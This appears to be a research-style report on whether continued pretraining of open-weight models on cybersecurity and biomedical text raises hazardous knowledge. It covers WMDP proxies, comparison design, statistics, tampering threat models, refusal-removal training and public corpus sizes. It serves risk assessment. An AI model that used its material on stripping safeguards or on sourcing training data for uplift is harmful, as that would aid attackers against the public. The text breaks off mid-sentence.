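# Continued pretraining of open-weight models for cybersecurity and life-science expertise: does it raise hazardous knowledge?

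## What continued pretraining is and how a gain in hazardous knowledge would be shown

A large language model is a program that predicts text using several billion adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the program on a very large body of writing. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further. In continued pretraining (CPT), a company or university trains a published model, called the base model, on a large collection of text from a single field, such as security advisories or biomedical papers, to increase its knowledge of the field.

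Most people who continue pretraining an open-weight model want a better assistant for a hospital, a laboratory or a security team. The same fields also hold knowledge that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-weight safeguards, opens with the point that a developer who publishes weights cannot recall the copies. Whether specialist training measurably raises hazardous knowledge is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the comparison used.

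### Predicting the next token

Models read text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. During pretraining the model sees a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then looks at the token that really came next and charges a penalty, the loss, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

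In this formula, N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. The penalty at a position is 0.69 if the model assigned the true token a probability of one half, 4.61 if it assigned one in a hundred, and zero if it assigned a probability of one. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

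Pretraining stores facts in the weights because they help prediction, even though the formula has no term for truth or usefulness. For example, a model that has to finish the sentence "the enzyme that unwinds DNA is called" does better if it has stored the word "helicase". A model that has only been through this stage, called a pretraining-only checkpoint, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. This limited how Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) could test the security model they built at Cisco, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. They had to leave out tests with open-ended answers, and they showed pretraining-only models five worked examples before each question so that the models could infer the task.

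### Further training, and retrieval

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as above and changes only the training text. Papers also call it domain-adaptive or continual pretraining. Kassianik and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and trained it on about 5.1 billion tokens of security writing. The choice of starting checkpoint matters. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a chat model on raw security text, but found that its earlier instruction training made this difficult, so they went back to the pretraining-only checkpoint it was built from.

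Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples of the desired behaviour, usually a question or instruction with a good answer. The loss has the same form as in continued pretraining, but it is normally summed only over the tokens of the answer. The datasets are much smaller. Medical fine-tuning sets range from a few thousand exam questions to just over a hundred thousand instructions, or at most tens of millions of tokens if each example is a few hundred tokens long. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to answer in a certain format using knowledge it already has. It can also add a small number of facts, though how many is disputed.

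In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of being trained on example answers. A person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to task x, the trainer adjusts the weights to maximise the average of r over answers the model produces. The method can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives, so it works poorly for teaching new facts but fairly well for improving reasoning from facts the model has already learned.

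Mid-training is the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then trained them on 50 billion more tokens with a higher share of instructional and specialist material. Other groups use synthetic text for this stage, which they make by having a language model rewrite a small expert corpus in many forms.

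Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, a search system finds documents and places them in the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. The model has access to this knowledge only while the documents remain in its input. Retrieval makes it harder to judge how much hazard continued pretraining adds, because a searchable library may give a user the same facts without any training.

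The literature uses these terms more loosely than this report does. O'Brien and colleagues use "adversarial fine-tuning" for two passes over 24,453 scientific documents, 305 million tokens altogether, with no questions or answers. This report would call that a small continued-pretraining run, about 1/1,800 the size of the 550 billion tokens the model had already been trained on. Conversely, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) counts several medical models as products of continued pretraining, although they were trained mainly on question sets and instructions, which this report calls fine-tuning. To know what a gain came from, a reader has to look at the training data rather than the label.

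### Forgetting and replay

All of a model's knowledge shares one set of weights. When the training text contains only security advisories, the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting them, and does not rise if the model gets worse at history or arithmetic. Researchers call this damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. They usually check for it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Kassianik and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 61.7% to 59.3% after the security training, which they describe as in line with earlier work.

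The standard remedy is replay, which mixes general text into the specialist text so that the model is still trained for general ability. Replay takes extra computing time and does not always help with the specialist goal. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed Wikipedia text into their biology documents, the knowledge they were measuring rose no more than it did without the Wikipedia text.

Forgetting also makes hazardous knowledge harder to measure. If a model learns a good deal of virology but becomes slightly worse at reading exam questions, its score on a virology test may not change. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the training had taught it no virology.

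### The four-arm comparison

A fair test needs four models, all from the same base:

- A: the base model as released
- B: the base model after supervised fine-tuning
- C: the base model after continued pretraining
- D: the base model after continued pretraining and then the same supervised fine-tuning as B

Let S be a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge. S(C) − S(A) is how much the specialist text adds to the score of the model as it stands. S(D) − S(B) is how much the text adds for someone who was going to fine-tune anyway, which includes nearly everyone who wants a usable assistant.

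Comparing D, the finished model, with A, the model anyone can download, can overstate what continued pretraining adds, because D has also been fine-tuned. Suppose the scores were 60 for A, 66 for B, 61 for C and 67 for D. D beats A by seven points, but six of those come from fine-tuning, which a hobbyist can do cheaply, and only one comes from continued pretraining.

The two differences may not match. If C beats A but D only matches B, fine-tuning alone reaches the same level, most likely because the base model already held the knowledge and needed help to express it. If C only matches A but D beats B, the specialist text added knowledge that the model could not use until fine-tuning taught it to answer. Comparing within these pairs also avoids differences in prompt format, because the models in each pair are of the same kind and can use the same style of prompt.

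Jeong and colleagues used a similar design. They compared ten medical language models, and two that also read images, with their own base models, so that the two models in a pair differed only in the medical training. They tested the pairs as released and again after fine-tuning both models on the same question sets, searching for the best training settings for each model separately. They also chose the prompt wording and worked examples separately for each model, because models are very sensitive to the form of a prompt and developers tend to settle on one that suits their own model. They found that using a single fixed prompt without a statistical test can make medical training look better than it is.

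Earlier work was rarely this careful. They list nine papers that introduced the models in their study. Three did not compare the new model with its base model, and none tested whether its improvements could be due to chance. Arm B is the easiest to leave out, since people who release a specialist model have little reason to publish a fine-tuned version of someone else's.

### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

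The comparison also needs a test. Researchers can't publish an exam on how to build a weapon, so they use a hazard proxy, a test of knowledge close to the dangerous material. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues from universities, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built for over $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Academics and consultants wrote the questions from models of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

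Li and colleagues call it a proxy because its questions cover knowledge more hazardous than textbook biology or general computer security but short of weapon instructions. Each question covers a precursor of the dangerous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it. They removed anything that a domain expert flagged as sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the rest against export-control rules.

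There is some encouraging evidence that the middle band tracks the far end. Li and colleagues tested two open-weight models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public set, before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. The comparison is loose, however, because with 122 questions the margin of error on a score is eight or nine points either way.

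Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. A rise in WMDP after continued pretraining therefore shows that the model has gained knowledge closely related to the hazards. It does not show uplift, which is how much better a person or system performs a task with the model than without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise states that differences in chemistry scores do not directly establish differences in the capacity for misuse.

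The three parts also measure somewhat different things. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 concern general knowledge of the materials and their properties. About 880 of the 1,987 cyber questions require the model to read machine code, source code or captured network traffic. Continued pretraining on security articles may do little for that skill, so a flat cyber score afterward would not be very surprising.

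The answer options have a more damaging weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers, without reading the question, scores 46% on the biology part. The same score can therefore reflect different amounts of knowledge. If a model that scores 60% guesses at random whenever it does not know, it knows about 47% of the answers. If it instead picks the longest option, and this works as well on the questions it does not know as on the others, it knows only about 26%. A model could switch between these strategies during training, or pick up other test-taking habits.

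O'Brien and colleagues responded by making two filtered versions. For the robust subset, they showed three other language models the options without the question and discarded every item that all three still got right, which left 868 of the 1,273. If the three had guessed independently at random, they would all have been right on about 20 items (1 in 64), so the 405 discarded items give a rough idea of how many leak their answers. The cloze subset has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. The model sees the question, and the test measures how probable it finds each answer as a continuation, corrected for length, so the model cannot compare the options. They removed questions that only make sense with all the options in view, such as those ending in "all of the above".

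An experiment by the same group shows why the filtering matters especially for specialist training. They trained models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong, expecting the false information to reduce hazardous knowledge. Scores often rose in models whose original training data had left out the sensitive biology. The false papers could not have taught the right answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training on biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. A gain on the unfiltered biology part after continued pretraining could partly come from the same effect.

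### Contamination

Contamination means that the test questions, or the text they are based on, appear in the training data. Jeong and colleagues left some medical models out of part of their analysis because those models had trained on the question sets that serve as the standard medical tests.

Overlap between the sources of the training text and those of the test questions is harder to judge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many WMDP biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably already in models' training data, so a model may recall a sentence without understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their 305-million-token training on a collection of biology papers that includes some Li's group had used to write the questions. The gains they measured are probably closer to the most that such text can raise a WMDP score than to what an ordinary collection of biology papers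 would produce.

Security tests have this problem throughout. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a security model, surveys the benchmarks and shows that question writers drew on public standards, textbooks and large public catalogues, including MITRE ATT&CK, which lists attackers' techniques, and CVE, which lists known software vulnerabilities. Developers of security models take training text from the same sources. Kassianik and colleagues dropped most of their automatic quality filters after finding that these removed, among other things, pages from both catalogues. A gain on such a test shows that a model has learned a public catalogue, which is real knowledge that analysts use every day, but leaves open whether it has learned anything beyond that catalogue.

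Contamination can also hide a gain. Developers of general models seldom disclose their training text, and Jeong and colleagues point out that a base model may already have been trained on the biomedical papers later used for continued pretraining. Training on them again adds little, so S(C) − S(A) is small even though the text contains much relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data end. The base model won't have seen those papers, but a developer doing continued pretraining must also keep them out of the specialist corpus.

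### How large a difference has to be

Even a clean test has a finite number of questions, and a model's score would change somewhat with different questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would score on an unlimited number of similar questions. When two models are tested independently and their scores are similar, the standard error of the difference is about √2 times that of either score.

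If two models each score near 60% on the 408 chemistry questions, each score has a standard error of 2.4 points, and the gap between the scores has a standard error of 3.4 points. The gap must reach 6.7 points, or 27 questions, to distinguish the models at the 95% level.

| Part of WMDP | Questions | 95% margin on one score near 60% | Gap needed between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 408 | ±4.8 points | 6.7 points |
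| Biology, robust subset | 868 | ±3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Biology, all | 1,273 | ±2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Cyber | 1,987 | ±2.2 points | 3.0 points |

Published margins of error agree with this arithmetic. For four models, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 95% intervals of about ±2 points on biology and between ±4.2 and ±4.6 on chemistry. These intervals are slightly narrower than the table's because the models score above 60%, and the error shrinks as a score moves away from one half. The robust subset removes the guessable questions, but its scores are less precise because fewer questions remain.

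If continued pretraining raised a model's true accuracy on WMDP chemistry by three percentage points, a comparison on the 408 questions that treats the before and after scores as independent would detect the gain only about one time in seven. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Conversely, a researcher who runs twenty comparisons at the 95% level should expect about one spurious difference even if the training did nothing.

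Kassianik and colleagues ran each test ten times, with fresh random choices in the model's output and in the worked examples, and their ± figures give the spread over those runs. On one test of 600 questions, that spread is about one point. The uncertainty from having only 600 questions is larger, about three and a half points at the scores in question, and rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce it. Training also involves randomness, so O'Brien and colleagues repeated their biology training four times per model, in two different ways, and plotted the mean and the spread.

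The gaps in the table assume that the two models' results are independent. In the four-arm comparison, the models answer the same questions and share a base, so their results will match on most questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Let b be the number of questions that only the specialist model answers correctly and c the number that only the base model does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and if the models' true accuracy is equal, its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

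Two unrelated models that each score 60% would disagree on 48% of the questions (196 of 408), which gives the same 6.7-point threshold. If a base model and its specialist descendant disagree on 15% (61 questions), the threshold falls to 3.8 points. The difference would pass the test if one model were right on 39 of those 61 questions and the other on 22, but would narrowly fail at 38 to 23. On the full biology part, the same rate of disagreement lowers the threshold to 2.1 points.

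Jeong and colleagues estimate uncertainty with the percentile bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result each time. If each draw uses the same questions for both models, this method also takes advantage of the pairing. Either calculation requires a record of which questions each model got right, so someone who has only two published percentages has to use the wider gaps in the table.

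## Four views on whether specialist training makes open models more dangerous

Researchers who agree on how to measure a gain still disagree about whether continued pretraining makes open-weight models more dangerous. Some expect specialist text to add expertise that tests of the released model miss. Others think general ability matters far more, that a model can look up what it has not memorised, or that attackers seldom fail because they lack written knowledge. Few people hold only one of these views. The OpenAI researchers who tested the company's open-weight release in 2025 gave arguments for three of them in one paper.

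### Specialist text adds expertise the released model lacks

The case for concern starts with evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards (cited in Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). If so, someone who wants a model to know more about virology or software flaws has to train it on more text.

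Builders of security models point to gaps in general training data. Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco wanted to put core security knowledge into a base model that other teams could fine-tune. They gathered their own text because they thought the large public collections suited security badly. One of these collections, FineWeb, keeps only pages that an automatic detector scores above a set confidence level as English. Security writing is full of code, abbreviations and broken sentences, so this filter would exclude valuable pages. Cisco's team dropped filters from its own pipeline that had done the same. A general model may therefore have been trained on trillions of tokens but few security advisories. This argument applies only to models whose developers use filters like FineWeb's, and many developers do not publish their filters.

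Some developers remove hazardous biology text from their training data, which leaves a gap that further pretraining could fill. For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology datasets to about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, then tried to raise the larger model's biological and cyber capabilities as far as they could, mostly by reinforcement learning. They list as a limitation that many harmful capabilities come from synthesising knowledge rather than from reasoning, so more pretraining, for example on the documents the filter had removed, might add more than reinforcement learning did. They did not try this, but an indirect comparison with an OpenAI model trained without the cut led them to suggest that an attacker might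 not gain much quickly this way.

Wallace and colleagues point out that training for general science or security work could produce hazardous ability as a by-product, even if the people doing the training intend no harm. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could acquire a dangerous capability from documents that are each innocuous, because several studies suggest that models can infer general facts from pieces scattered through their training data. They leave open how much text this would take and whether it happens in practice. If it does, screening a specialist corpus one document at a time will not catch it.

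### Testing a model as others could modify it

OpenAI argues that if later training can add expertise, testing the released version of a model only partly shows how dangerous it could be. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the models, says a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace and colleagues complain that other developers mostly report how often a model refuses unsafe requests. They call it a key flaw that these figures describe only the released version.

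Casper and colleagues consider tests under "tampering" necessary for any full assessment of an open-weight model. Tampering includes fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights), steering the model's internal activity and other changes that users can make. Without such tests, a developer may miss harmful ability that a modest change would bring out. Judging only the released version also gives developers an incentive to add superficial safeguards that pass the test but can be removed by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, one per organisation. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests. The researchers caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them.

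Nobody can test every modification. Even an ordinary fine-tuning attack involves choices of data, algorithm, learning rate and number of steps, and trying all the combinations would take far too much computing time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to reason about a distribution of possible variants instead of a single system. It treats ordinary tests, which look only at a model's answers to prompts, as a lower bound on the worst case, and it considers capability tests after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release.

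The framework's list of modifications includes fine-tuning, model editing, merging and the insertion of hidden behaviours, but does not list continued pretraining separately. The omission matters because the attacker that Wallace and colleagues had in mind could presumably afford this method. They assumed someone with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of additional training. Casper and colleagues note that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that withstands thousands of training steps. They are unsure whether obtaining the training data is a real obstacle. It is more likely to be one for continued pretraining, which needs much more text.

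### The defensive case for specialist models

Builders of security models argue that publishing them would help defenders catch up with attackers. Kassianik and colleagues write that serious attackers already have the computing power and data to train private models, while defenders lack clean public datasets and work with commercial models whose safety rules interfere with security questions.

Defenders need much of what attackers know. Cisco's team describes pilots in which the model extracts attackers' techniques from written reports, ranks flaws by how easily someone could exploit them and suggests routes an intruder might take through a network. It also drafts reports on penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. A model that refused to discuss attacks would help little with these tasks. Biology has no close parallel, because treating patients seldom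 requires thinking like an attacker.

The claim about serious attackers has no source, and it covers only those with ample resources. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) addresses everyone else, arguing that open weights let more people use and build on existing capabilities without oversight. It acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but it is still concerned about highly motivated attackers. Someone who can download a security model but could never train one gains from its release, regardless of what well-funded groups already have.

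A release also adds less if something similar is already public. WhiteRabbitNeo, one of the earliest open security models, came in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and its developers tuned it for offensive work and left it uncensored. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open models people could already download, but they also warn that a series of releases can bring open models to a dangerous level through small steps. Suppose each new model raises the best score on a hazard test by two points, but the test can only detect differences of four points or more. Ten releases would raise the best score by twenty points, yet no comparison between one model and the next would show a significant change.

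### General ability dominates

Sceptics of specialist training doubt that it adds much or that any gain lasts. Jeong and colleagues describe a pattern in medical AI in which a company releases a more capable general model and a medical version of it follows. By then, earlier medical models may already be out of date. When Jeong and colleagues wrote, Meta's general Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters ranked above an older medical model with 70 billion on a public leaderboard of medical question sets. They suggest that strong general models already hold much of the relevant knowledge, perhaps because these models were trained on the same papers as the medical ones.

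If specialist training adds g points on some test, and general models of the same size improve by r points a year, the specialist keeps its lead for g/r years, or six months if g = 3 and r = 6. However, anyone can repeat the specialist training on the new general model, so the specialist's advantage disappears for good only if g shrinks as base models improve. It should shrink if the new base model was already trained on the specialist text, but it need not if developers deliberately filter that text out.

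In cybersecurity, the argument depends more on a model's skill than on what it has read. An attack on a network takes many steps, and the attacker has to recover when one fails. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, most of the failures they saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and training on more security advisories would not fix those problems.

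Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model announced in April 2026, also provides good evidence that general training can produce hazardous skill. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely finish beginners' exercises. Mythos Preview is weaker evidence that specialist text adds nothing, because Anthropic has not published the pretraining data, and a model trained on a lot of code has probably also been trained on a lot of text about flaws in code.

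### The model can look the knowledge up

Casper and colleagues point out that a model that can search the web does not have to memorise a fact if it can find a document that contains it. They cite O'Brien's group, which found that a model trained on data that excluded hazardous biology could still answer questions on the subject when the relevant text was in its input. The operator of a closed model can monitor what users ask and refuse to help, but a person who runs an open-weight model privately controls the search tool and can disable such restrictions.

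Retrieving documents also has advantages over storing knowledge in a model's weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browsing tool partly so that it could fetch information newer than its training data, which end in June 2024. OpenAI also observes that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and hallucinate more, and that looking things up tends to reduce hallucinations. Both points matter in security, where people constantly report new flaws. SecGemini, a security version of Google's Gemini Flash model, is connected to live threat information, according to Kassianik and colleagues. In biology, Wallace and colleagues credit most of their gains to the browsing tool and to training that removed refusals.

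If this view is right, withholding a specialist model would protect little, since the same documents would remain available to any strong general model.

The weak point is the search, because someone has to know roughly what exists before they can look for it, and recognise a good source when they find one. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than other people at finding answers on the web to questions in their own field. They think it intuitive that the same is true of language models, though to their knowledge nobody had tested this directly in large models. If it is true, specialist training and retrieval strengthen each other. The experiment by O'Brien's group would then be a poor guide to a model working alone, because the experimenters had already chosen the right document.

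### Written knowledge is not what stops attackers

A specialist corpus contains only what people have written down. Scholars of weapons programmes place great weight on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and cannot fully put into words. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counts it, together with specialised expertise, among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 study of such programmes. For example, one of OpenAI's question sets includes problems whose answers only people who have tried a procedure themselves would know, and others that require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.

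*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a related argument by Collins and Thorne about science in general. They argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgements formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently access those conversations. Their point applies closely to continued pretraining, although they are not writing about weapons, because a model could train on every published paper in a subject without access to the conversations in which specialists decide which papers to ignore.

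An attacker with physical aims also needs materials, equipment and the will to continue after failures. Suppose the chance of finding the written knowledge is 0.8, the chances of mastering the hands-on skills, obtaining the materials and sustaining the work are 0.1 each, and all four are independent. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.1³, or 8 in 10,000. A model that supplied all the written knowledge would raise that chance only to 10 in 10,000.

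Changing these invented numbers shows where the argument could fail. If the chance of finding the written knowledge without help were 0.2, a model that supplied all of it would multiply the overall chance by five. If the model could also diagnose failed experiments, and so raised the chance of mastering the hands-on skills from 0.1 to 0.2, that alone would double the overall chance. The view therefore holds only if capable attackers can already find most of the written knowledge and having more of it does not help with the other obstacles.

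Both are in dispute. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, gives the view some support. It cites controlled studies in which language models added little to what participants could do with the internet, though one of the studies used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It also describes an analysis according to which people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to language models raised novices' performance, often to expert level, and infers that models may be lowering the barrier. The participants worked at computers, however, so it is uncertain whether this applies to laboratory work.

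The argument is weakest in cybersecurity. A cyberattacker needs no biological or chemical materials, the model can operate the tools itself, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest that models are getting better at sustaining long operations.

### What each view predicts

The disagreements come down to four factual questions.

| Question | Specialist text adds expertise | General ability dominates | The model can look it up | Written knowledge is not the obstacle |
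|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there much specialist text that base models have not read? | Yes, including text that filters removed | Little, and less with each new base model | Perhaps, but a search can reach it | Perhaps, but it leaves out hands-on skill |
| Does continued pretraining beat the base model, and fine-tuning alone? | Yes, both | By little or nothing | Possibly, if neither model can search | Possibly, on written tests |
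| Do the gains reach hazardous tasks? | Yes | No; those improve with general ability | No further than the documents alone would take the base model | Not laboratory work; perhaps some computer tasks |
| Does retrieval do the same job? | No; a specialist searches and reads better | Mostly, if the general model is strong | Yes | For written knowledge, but that changes little |

A rise in WMDP scores would resolve only part of the disagreement. If a model given both continued pretraining and fine-tuning clearly outscored one given only fine-tuning, that would be evidence against the view that general ability matters most. The result would still be consistent with the views that a search tool would do as well and that attackers lack skill rather than facts. Testing the search view requires giving the base model the same documents and letting it search them itself, and testing the skill view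 requires measuring uplift.

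## How much specialist text is public and what training on it costs

Continued pretraining takes billions of tokens of text on a subject, and some fields have published far more than others. Kassianik and colleagues note that developers in other fields often use tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas most security models had trained on fewer than two billion. To build a larger security dataset, they crawled the web and collected over 4 TiB of raw data. After stripping out page code and discarding about nine in ten files as low-quality or irrelevant, they had just under 25 GiB of clean text, or 5.1 billion tokens.

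### The main collections

Two other teams started from FineWeb, the general web collection that Cisco's team rejected, and picked out the security pages. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at the security company Trend Micro extracted 2.57 billion tokens this way for *Primus* and added 0.19 billion from sources they chose themselves. The *RedSage* team found 89.8 billion candidate tokens among FineWeb's 17.2 trillion, about half of one percent. They trained on only the most recent part, 11.7 billion tokens, plus 0.85 billion from selected websites, manuals and technical standards. The 11.7 billion includes general educational text added for replay, equal to 30% of the security text, so perhaps 9 billion of those tokens concern security.

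*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a dataset, intended mainly for fine-tuning, that the Spanish company Alias Robotics gathered through its own security software. It contains logs of 230,935 sessions in which people used language models for security work, with 26 million prompts and 18.07 TB of data. The storage size overstates the amount of distinct text because each logged request includes the earlier messages sent with it. The prompts average about 625 characters, so they total about 16 billion characters, or roughly 4 billion tokens.

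Biomedicine has much more public text. PubMed, the index run by the US National Library of Medicine, lists over 35 million papers. If 25 million of them have a 250-word abstract, the abstracts alone come to about 8 billion tokens. The library's full-text archive, PubMed Central, has an open-access subset of several million articles. Five million articles of 4,500 words each would make 30 billion tokens. S2ORC, a collection from the Allen Institute for AI, covers all academic subjects and had full text for about 8 million papers at its 2020 release. For *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), Chen and colleagues combined PubMed Central articles, abstracts, clinical guidelines and a little general text into a corpus of more than 40 billion tokens.

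Medical writing is also fairly common on the ordinary web. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) classified 5.1 billion of the 234.8 billion words in the German part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, as medical. That share, about 2.2%, is roughly four times what RedSage's team found for security. The comparison is loose because the languages and the sorting methods differ.

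*ChemPile* (Mirza, Alampara and Ríos-García, 2025) presents an open collection of over 75 billion tokens that includes chemistry textbooks, papers, code and molecular data. In their review *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) call it the only open-source chemistry dataset large enough for pretraining. The total overstates the amount of prose, because the three largest parts, which make up 16 billion tokens or over a fifth of the collection, hold crystal structures, reaction records and molecular features calculated by software. Patent offices also publish chemical patents in full, which are another large public source.

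| Corpus | Main sources | Size | Availability and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's security corpus, from Kassianik and colleagues | Web crawl and selected security sites | 25 GiB, 5.1 billion tokens | Closed, though the trained model is public |
| Primus, from Yu and colleagues | FineWeb, security sites, threat reports | 2.76 billion tokens | Public, ODC-By |
| *RedSage* | FineWeb, manuals, standards, security sites | 11.7 billion tokens, plus 0.85 billion selected | Public |
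| CAI Dataset, from Mayoral-Vilches | Logs of security work with language models | 26 million prompts, 18.07 TB | Partner organisations and selected customers only |
| PubMed abstracts | Biomedical journals | Over 35 million records, perhaps 8 billion tokens | Free to download; publishers may hold copyright |
| PubMed Central open-access subset | Full biomedical articles | Several million articles, tens of billions of tokens | Free to download; licence varies by article |
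| S2ORC | Papers in all academic subjects | About 8 million full texts at first release | Available for research; papers keep their own terms |
| Meditron's mixture | PubMed Central, abstracts, guidelines | Over 40 billion tokens | Built mostly from public sources |
| German medical corpus, from Doll and colleagues | FineWeb2 | 7.3 million documents, 5.1 billion words | Source collection under ODC-By |
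| ChemPile, from Mirza and colleagues | Papers, textbooks, code, molecular databases | 250 GB, over 75 billion tokens | Open |

The corpora in the table overlap, so their sizes cannot be added up. Primus and RedSage both draw on FineWeb, and RedSage's selected documents include 68 million tokens taken directly from Primus. The Meditron mixture consists largely of the two PubMed sources listed above it. The distinct public security text gathered so far is therefore probably closer to ten billion tokens than the twenty billion one might infer from the table.

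### Why security text is scarce

Security is a small subject on the web, and much of what people write about it is short or repetitive. Good sources are scarce even in the hand-chosen part of Primus, which has 191 million tokens. Just over half of those come from 559,054 records of software vulnerabilities that Yu and colleagues gathered, which average only 175 tokens each. Another third comes from the websites of security companies, which can include product descriptions and company profiles. Books contribute 2.9 million tokens, about as much as twenty-two books of 100,000 words. RedSage's team left out books and other private material so that they could publish everything they used.

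The supply is smaller still once duplicates are removed, so a token count that includes them is a poor measure of how much a model can learn. FineWeb's developers remove repeated pages within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. When Yu and colleagues removed the repeats from 15.3 billion tokens of likely security text, only 2.57 billion remained. They trained one model on 0.23 billion tokens with duplicates and another on the same amount without, and the second did better on security questions.

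General web filters discard some of the rest. Kassianik and colleagues give the example of FineWeb's English filter, which would drop a 2016 record of a flaw in MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. The record contains a clear English sentence about the flaw, but most of it is version numbers, package names, dates and links, and it scores below the filter's threshold of 0.65.

Other filters remove text that shows signs of careless writing. The rules used for C4, an older web collection, remove lines that do not end in punctuation and whole documents that contain a curly bracket. Code is full of both, so Yu and colleagues switched off those two rules. They kept a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss L defined earlier, so a model that gives every true token a probability of one in a hundred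 has a perplexity of 100. Their reference model had trained on Wikipedia and would give command lines a high perplexity, so they inspected each source and set its threshold by hand.

The English filter probably matters less than Cisco's example suggests. Two teams found billions of tokens of security text in FineWeb after filtering, so the filter seems to remove mainly structured records and leave most articles. Public bodies distribute those records in bulk, and RedSage's team added 194,134 of them from the US National Vulnerability Database. Developers of general models can do the same, but only if they know the records are missing.

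### How a relevance classifier works

To find security pages among billions of others, teams use a relevance classifier, a small model that scores how likely each page is to be about security. They train it on pages labelled relevant or irrelevant, run it over the whole collection and keep every page above a chosen score.

Cisco's team began with a list of about 800 security terms and accepted any page that contained one. This caught most security pages but also many that mentioned a term in passing. They replaced it with a classifier trained on 26,000 pages, half of them relevant, that a larger language model had labelled. It reached an F1 score of 0.924. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pages that are truly relevant, with recall, the share of relevant pages that the classifier accepts:

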